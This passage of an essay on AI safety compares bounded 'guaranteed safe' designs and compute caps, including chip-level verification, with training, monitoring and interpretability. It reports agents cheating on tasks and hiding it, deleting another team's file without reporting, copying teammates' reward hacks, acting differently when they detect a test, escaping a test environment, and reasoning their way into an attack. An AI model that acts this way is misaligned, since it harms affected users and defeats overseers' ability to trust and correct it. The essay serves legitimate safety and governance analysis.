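Even a ruler with absolute authority depends on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. AI systems that did this work and always obeyed would remove that check. Microsoft's requirement that models never resist correction protects people from a disobedient model, but it would also make the model obey whoever gained control of the correction process. A proof of safety might not prevent such misuse, because a system for tracking political opponents could meet every limit on physical harm.

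One possible reply is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. Another team in Ammann's programme, led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, is studying law-following AI. Such a system could refuse illegal orders and still accept shutdown, so its overseers could stop it without being able to use it for anything they liked. But overseers who can also retrain the system can train it to stop refusing, and a government that controls the legislature can change the law.

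It would be safer to put part of this restriction outside the model and divide control over it. For example, a gate could reject any task outside a public specification, and changing the specification could require digital signatures from five of seven independent bodies. This would limit what one corrupt official could do, but it would not protect against five corrupt bodies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the separation of powers and safe rule changes to future research. Any such arrangement also fails if a group has a copy of the model and enough computers to run it without the gate.

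## Combining bounded designs with limits on computing power

Anyone with a model's files can copy them quickly, but the chips that train and run the most capable models are expensive, and only a few companies can make them. Some proposals for controlling AI therefore limit compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a system. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and measure computing speed in FLOP per second.

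Limits on computing power and bounded designs could each make up for a weakness in the other. In the illustrative risk budget for the waterworks, the largest entry was the 10% chance that somebody runs a dangerous system outside the scheme. A gate cannot reduce that chance, but a cap on compute might, by preventing anyone from building an unbounded system while world models and verifiers mature. A cap would also reduce some of the commercial pressure on companies that sell bounded agents.

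A cap on computing power needs a way to verify compliance, since neither the United States nor China would halt a training run on the other's word. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the compute a cluster has used among the facts that rivals could check with formal methods, without trusting each other. Useful bounded systems would also make a cap easier to accept, because a country could comply and still use AI to find drugs or run a power grid.

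### Caps, liability and tiers

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard caps. No more than $10^{27}$ FLOP could go into any output of an AI model, and no model could run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report the compute behind every model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach the reporting speed and would need several months to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

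Aguirre wants these caps to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He accepts that caps this high would probably not prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to do serious damage, and he relies on liability to deal with those systems. In his view, the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Every company responsible for the product would be liable, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this regime by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or is reliably controllable. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous training.

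The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same three properties and the same caps to sort AI systems into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Pass a safety audit that includes red-teaming |
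| RT2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Win approval for a numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Win approval for a safety and security plan | Formally verify controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | Over $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in use | No training until an international agreement lifts the cap | No deployment until then |

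The Institute defines a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, and as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. In February 2025 the Institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in RT2, judging it general and intelligent but not autonomous. Today's leading agents also work through long tasks by themselves, so they would probably fall under RT3.

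The Institute expects proof that an RT3 system will never resist being switched off, and nobody can yet prove this about a large language model. The tier would therefore effectively ban agents built on these models until developers redesigned them. The Institute hopes that AI will soon write verifiable programs to replace today's neural networks. Meanwhile, a company could remove its system's autonomy and qualify for RT2, which requires a bound on the risk instead of a formal proof. Companies have little market incentive to build bounded systems, and this difference in requirements would give them one.

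The tiers fit narrow but dangerous systems less well. An AI that knew more virology than any human expert, but had no autonomy or generality, would need only an audit under RT1. Aguirre thinks it should probably go in a higher tier.

### A stricter agreement led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning all training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned its training.

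The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing council. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Outside a monitored site, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt their projects.

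Aguirre's estimate implies that an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s running constantly would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week and $10^{24}$ in about two years. The owner of a small cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring rule, but would need much longer to exceed the ban's limit.

The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

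A cap based only on compute applies equally to bounded and unbounded designs. With only $10^{24}$ FLOP, LawZero's Predictor would probably fall well short of today's best models, whereas Aguirre's cap would allow it plenty of compute. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so those models could still write proofs and draft world models. They also make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Their agreement would give researchers more time to develop bounded designs but much less compute to train them.

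### Checking compute on the chip

Under the draft agreement, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, a design described by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and davidad in 2025, would shift much of their work to the hardware. It adds to each AI chip a small "guarantee processor" that monitors how the chip is working and what data it exchanges. A secure enclosure surrounds both and can disable the chip if somebody tries to open the enclosure. The design would be public so that rival governments could examine it. The guarantees are flexible because the governments could agree on new rules after the chips were in use.

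Such a processor could record how many operations the chip performs, which program it runs and which other chips it communicates with. It could also help establish where the chip is. Aguirre describes a method in which a trusted station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.

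The processor could then refuse work that breaks the rules. For example, it could limit the size of a cluster by blocking connections to chips that are not on an approved list, or hold a model below a set speed. It could also require a licence that covers only a small amount of computation, so that the authorities could switch off a model by refusing to renew its licence. Aguirre suggests that several independent authorities could share this power, with each licence needing signatures from a certain number of them.

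A count for each chip would not be enough to enforce a cap on training. Suppose the cap is $10^{27}$ FLOP, and a developer spends $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on a model in one data centre, then moves the model to another and spends the same amount again. The model's total of $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP exceeds the cap, even though neither site does. The count therefore has to accompany the model. When the first site saves the model, its chips could attach a signed record of the total so far. Chips at the second site would continue training only if the model had such a record, and would add their own operations to the total.

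Rivals also need to know that the chips in a data centre are the ones the proofs describe. Dickson objected that nobody can know this about any machine, because its circuits may differ from those in the proof or contain a backdoor. Ammann replied that cryptography can tie a proof certificate to a particular system, possibly with the help of flexHEG.

In a simple version, the certificate contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified program. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that no other chip has. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of chips and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, and the chip is working as designed, the machine has loaded the verified program.

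This answers Dickson's objection for software, but much of it still stands for hardware. A manufacturer could add a backdoor, or a government laboratory could extract a chip's key and use it to sign false records. Inspectors could respond by taking apart a random sample of chips. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips in a very large data centre, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

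Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version of his controls, and compares these to the features that let Apple lock a stolen device remotely. But Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature and point out that owners could avoid them by not installing the necessary update, so their plan starts with finding the chips. In May 2026, Ammann still listed the link between proofs and real systems as an open problem.

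### How well compute measures danger

Even a perfectly verified count of compute helps only if the most dangerous systems also take the most compute. There is evidence that this connection is loose. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Aguirre's cap is more than ten times higher, so it would not have prevented any of these models.

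backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to produce dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ every year, something that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

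$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that $g$ is about six. At that rate, what needs $10^{27}$ FLOP today will need

$$\frac{10^{27}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25}$$

in two years, and less than $10^{24}$ in four. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three, which gives about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ after two years. With sixfold gains, 16 chips could do in a little over two years what takes 1,000 of the same chips today.

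The danger from small clusters will probably grow more slowly than this calculation suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help very little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP but four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A group with a small hidden cluster would therefore miss part of the improvement that the largest developers get.

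A cap on training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a gate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with closed models available to the public, one of which had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both figures leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

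If only the leading companies stopped, open-weight developers might catch up within months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Followers could take longer if they rely on copying the leaders, who would no longer be producing anything new to copy. But even a year would be a short time for the work that bounded designs still need, such as modelling a city's water supply well enough to support a guarantee. To gain more time, a cap would have to cover the followers too, and take effect before anyone published a dangerous model.

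### Lower thresholds, capability triggers and caps on agency

Governments could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a cap that starts at $10^{27}$ FLOP would have to fall to about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ after one year and $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ after three. It would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong for governments to monitor even if they could. This is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry that sudden jumps in efficiency would leave no time to adjust the threshold. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of normal progress at their threefold yearly rate.

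A second option is to limit what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits, based partly on *pretraining loss*, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and a lower loss means it predicts text better.

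Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss alone would be a poor limit, partly because it does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. It would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think such a limit would help, but they prefer other measures and agree that companies could game this one.

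Kaplan also proposes tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the danger than a count of computing operations is. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then somebody could steal it or use it. A model that recognises a test may also distort the result. Capability triggers therefore need to be set low enough that the first model to cross one cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

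The third option is to cap agency. Boddy and Joseph propose a legal maximum, which they compare to the compute caps in draft treaties. Unlike a compute cap, it would leave developers free to train a very large model that only makes predictions. But it would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector would need access to the inside of every model and a working measure of agency. Anyone with a model's weights could also turn its agency back up after the inspection, and that change would be much easier to hide than a large data centre.

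*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes auditing how companies divide all their compute, which would avoid having to decide how large a single training run may be. In its example, a company uses 51% of its compute to serve customers and reduces the share it spends on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. A limit on that share would also cover many of the experiments through which companies discover more efficient algorithms. Dean and Larsen think their basic auditing method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. The limit need not hold back work on verifiers or world models, although auditors would have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable.

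Compute thresholds seem most useful for deciding which developers to inspect. Large clusters are expensive and hard to hide, so a low threshold can bring nearly every serious developer to a regulator's attention. Tests of capability and autonomy can then determine which duties apply. A hard cap at a higher level of compute would still be worth having as a backstop, as long as governments were prepared to lower it.

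### Where governments stand

The compute thresholds in force today impose duties on developers but do not cap how much computing power they may use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

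IT之家 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish considers a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations too high to use alone. He said relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the regulations. Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold a starting point, but since June 2026 the company has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

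The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. The Future of Life Institute's RT3 has a similar effect, since its definition of AGI now seems to fit commercial agents. Congress has not passed the bill, and Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

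An international cap on computing power is further off. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. In May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers for powerful AI had become less likely. The Safeguarded AI programme's turn to cybersecurity is a sensible choice for researchers who cannot negotiate treaties, but it would do little to stop someone from building dangerous AI outside the scheme.

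Scher and colleagues suggest working toward their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Some of this has started voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. A rival government would probably want its own inspectors, or chips it could check itself, before limiting its own AI based on such figures.

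## How the approach compares with other ways of making AI safe

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly use safety methods that need no world model or proof. They train a model to behave well, test it before release and monitor it in use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* arranges such methods in two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and the second is to prevent severe harm if that training fails. The table compares these methods, and a halt to development, with a bounded design.

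| Approach | What people must trust | Tasks covered | What failure looks like | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded design with a verified gate | The world model, the specification, and that nothing bypasses the gate | Those that people can model and specify | A valid proof lets a harmful plan through | Writing the models, and good work the gate refuses |
| Training in good values or written principles | That the training worked and holds in new situations | Nearly all | The model breaks its principles, perhaps unnoticed | Training and retesting every new model |
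| AI-assisted supervision | The assistants, and the people who judge with their help | Those whose results people can judge with help | Assistants and people miss the same fault | Extra computation and reviewers' time |
| Tests against capability thresholds | That the tests bring out what the model can do | Nearly all, but only for dangers somebody thought to test | A dangerous model passes | Delayed or restricted releases |
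| Reading a model's internal workings | That researchers interpret the readings correctly | Nearly all, if researchers have access to the model's internals | Researchers miss a harmful plan | Specialist research |
| Monitoring and containment | The monitors and the barriers | Most, but fewer as the limits get tighter | Harm goes undetected, or operators notice it too late | Blocked requests and slower work |
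| Stopping development | That governments can find anyone who continues | None that need more capable AI | Somebody continues in secret | The benefits of better AI |

### How reliable trained behaviour is

Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding the responses that people or other AIs judge best, sometimes using written principles such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. This training does not require a mathematical definition of harm, and if it goes well, the model applies what it learned from examples to cases that nobody foresaw. Training is therefore the main alternative to bounded designs, and recent tests give some idea of how reliable it is.

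The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

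OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. The individual figures are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too wide for this to matter much.

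These numbers are helpful to somebody who wants a useful product. A company can pick a model that rarely cheats, check its important work and accept occasional failures, as it does with human staff. Most failures also seem to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified and cover only what users noticed.

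The same cheating rates are far too high for somebody who wants a guarantee. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. If, for illustration, one cheat in 10,000 causes a catastrophe, the best model on the tracker would cause one in about 1.25 million runs. That is 800 times too many for a society that tolerates one in a billion. Training would have to bring cheating down to one run in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 runs without a cheat to be 95% confident that it had, whereas Gray Swan repeated each variant of its scenarios five times.

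Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may also cheat more in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. The habit carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In a bounded multi-agent system, a gate that rejects a bad proposal but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore cause more bad proposals, so designers should probably keep rejected work out of the shared record.

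Some apparent cheating comes from vague instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test in which OpenAI's Astra was supposed to show its own ability but used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" in the instructions as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played all five games without the program and lost. Five games is a small sample, but the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

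Clear rules don't always work so well. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under such instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in similar tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

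### Supervising, testing and reading models

Training on human judgement gets harder as AI models start to do work that people can't judge. Google DeepMind therefore wants AI to help with the judging. For example, an AI critic might point to one line in a long program and explain how it leaks passwords, which a programmer could then confirm in a minute. Like a proof certificate, the fault is hard to find but easy to check. An accepted proof covers every case in the formal model, whereas there may still be faults when critics report nothing. But critics can examine things that nobody can formalise, such as whether a news summary is misleading.

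Tests against capability thresholds check whether a model is capable of serious harm, and developers need stronger safeguards only if it is. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A regulator could not compare either rating with a limit such as one in a million. However, the card covers a model that people use, and no one has a numerical bound for such a model.

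Google DeepMind's version assumes that capabilities grow without large sudden jumps, so that testers can see a threshold coming. It also gives testers who attack its safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because outside attackers may try harder.

Testers can learn more if they can see what is going on inside the model. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the readings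 suggest that training has not fully achieved this. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

Interpretability could eventually support numerical bounds as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that researchers might break a network into parts and combine the parts' failure rates, as engineers do for a car with several kinds of sensor. Researchers would need to be able to identify the parts, and to know either that the parts fail independently or how their failures are related. For now, Google DeepMind treats interpretability as an aid to its other methods.

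### Monitoring, containing and stopping

Google DeepMind's second line of defence limits the AI's access and monitors what it does, as a company might with an employee it has reason to distrust. Ammann notes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this work, often called AI control, has much in common with guaranteed safe AI. Both aim at systems of similar capability, and both try to get useful work from a powerful system without necessarily aligning it. The main difference is that control relies largely on monitors, whose error rates people estimate by testing, while guaranteed safe AI relies on proofs. Monitors can therefore be used right away on tasks such as answering emails, whereas a proof could give much more confidence about a power grid but requires somebody to model the grid first.

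Anthropic's safeguards against misuse give some idea of how much filtering disrupts the use of a commercial product. The company releases one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. In the first version, the safeguards passed certain queries to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that they sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

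*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cybersecurity safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack was on the weaker fallback model. Formal gates carry the same risk if their designers check the backup controller less carefully than the main one. Still, the 5.1-point drop is small compared with the sixfold increase in token use that predictive guardrails caused for some agents.

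Stopping development is the only alternative here that doesn't depend on anyone controlling a more capable system. Like caps on compute, it depends on enforcement. It would sacrifice a great deal if the other methods would have worked, but the sacrifice would clearly be justified if they would have failed. It is hard to know in advance whether they will work, which is why some people want a pause to find out and others think a pause is unjustified.

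### The case for methods that work on today's models

The main advantage of the alternatives is that people can use them now, on existing models. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it concentrates on measures that developers can quickly add to their current training methods. It accepts that other approaches might give firmer theoretical guarantees but doubts that they will be ready in time. The alternatives also cover open-ended conversation, which guaranteed safe AI does not. For example, even a perfect gate on every power station would not protect someone whom a chatbot is talking into a delusion.

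Trained behaviour is improving too. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody has built a bounded design for general work, so the approach has no comparable record there.

However, risk can rise even as the failure rate falls. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. If the rate fell by a factor of three while the average harm from each failure grew tenfold, the expected harm would more than triple. Google DeepMind's plan is also limited to AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new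 risks from superintelligence for later.

Bounded designs may cost less in the long run. Ammann points out that the same world model and specification can be used with successive AIs, whereas a company has to train and test each new model afresh. This argument applies better to a water supply, which changes slowly, than to a market that the AIs themselves keep changing.

### Combining the layers

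Lu and Bengio argue for using several of these methods together because the accidents of 2026 had several causes. In the gym incident, the agent used poor judgement and the booking system lacked a permission check. Fixing either would have protected the person at the front of the queue. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However, task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Better training might have stopped it at that point, as might a barrier that worked regardless of the agent's reasons.

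In their architecture, an agent might propose installing a software patch. A predictor such as Scientist AI estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability. Conventional software confirms that the agent has permission and the right target, and independent verifiers check what they can. The system can then install the patch, add restrictions, request a new plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A proof can cover the parts that people know how to specify, such as the permission check, while estimates cover the rest.

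How much the second layer adds depends on which attempts reach it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{gate misses it} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

If a model attempts something harmful in 0.8% of runs and the gate misses 1% of those attempts, harm occurs in 0.008% of runs. But training tends to remove the misbehaviour that developers can recognise, and the misbehaviour that remains may also be hard for the gate to detect. If the gate misses half of the attempts, harm occurs in 0.4% of runs.

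Safety layers therefore help most when they fail for different reasons. An AI monitor may accept the same plausible excuse as the agent it watches, as one of Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. A proof checker does not assess excuses, but it can fail because of bugs, gaps in the world model or missing rules. Good training makes those gaps less dangerous, because a model that seldom looks for loopholes will find fewer of them.

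### Can one layer be a guarantee?

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In the discussion below Ammann's defence, a commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as a source of such layers. The commenter added that, if so, the name is a misnomer, because "guarantee doesn't evoke swiss cheese at all".

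In reply, Ammann disagreed with this view of the approach. The commenter thought that anything short of a cure-all had to be Swiss cheese. Another reader said that guaranteed safe AI may not be Swiss cheese itself but may still be one part of a portfolio that is. Ammann argues for such a portfolio, and for having the best available protection ready at every stage.

Steve Omohundro takes a stricter position in the same discussion. He thinks that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. On this view, adding unproven layers only delays the failure. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw are some evidence for his view. But his argument also applies to the unproven parts of a verified system, such as its world model, so the system would still need other layers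 to monitor those parts.

The commenter's account of what the proofs contribute seems the most useful. On this account, they confine possible errors to two places, the gap between the world and the model and the gap between what people want and what the specification says. A safety layer of this kind can still fail, but people know where to look for the errors. An engineer can honestly call its bound a guarantee if the assumptions are stated with it, much as a bridge's load limit assumes sound steel and inspection for rust. Labelling a product "guaranteed safe" without stating those assumptions would encourage customers to switch off the monitoring that the guarantee depends on.
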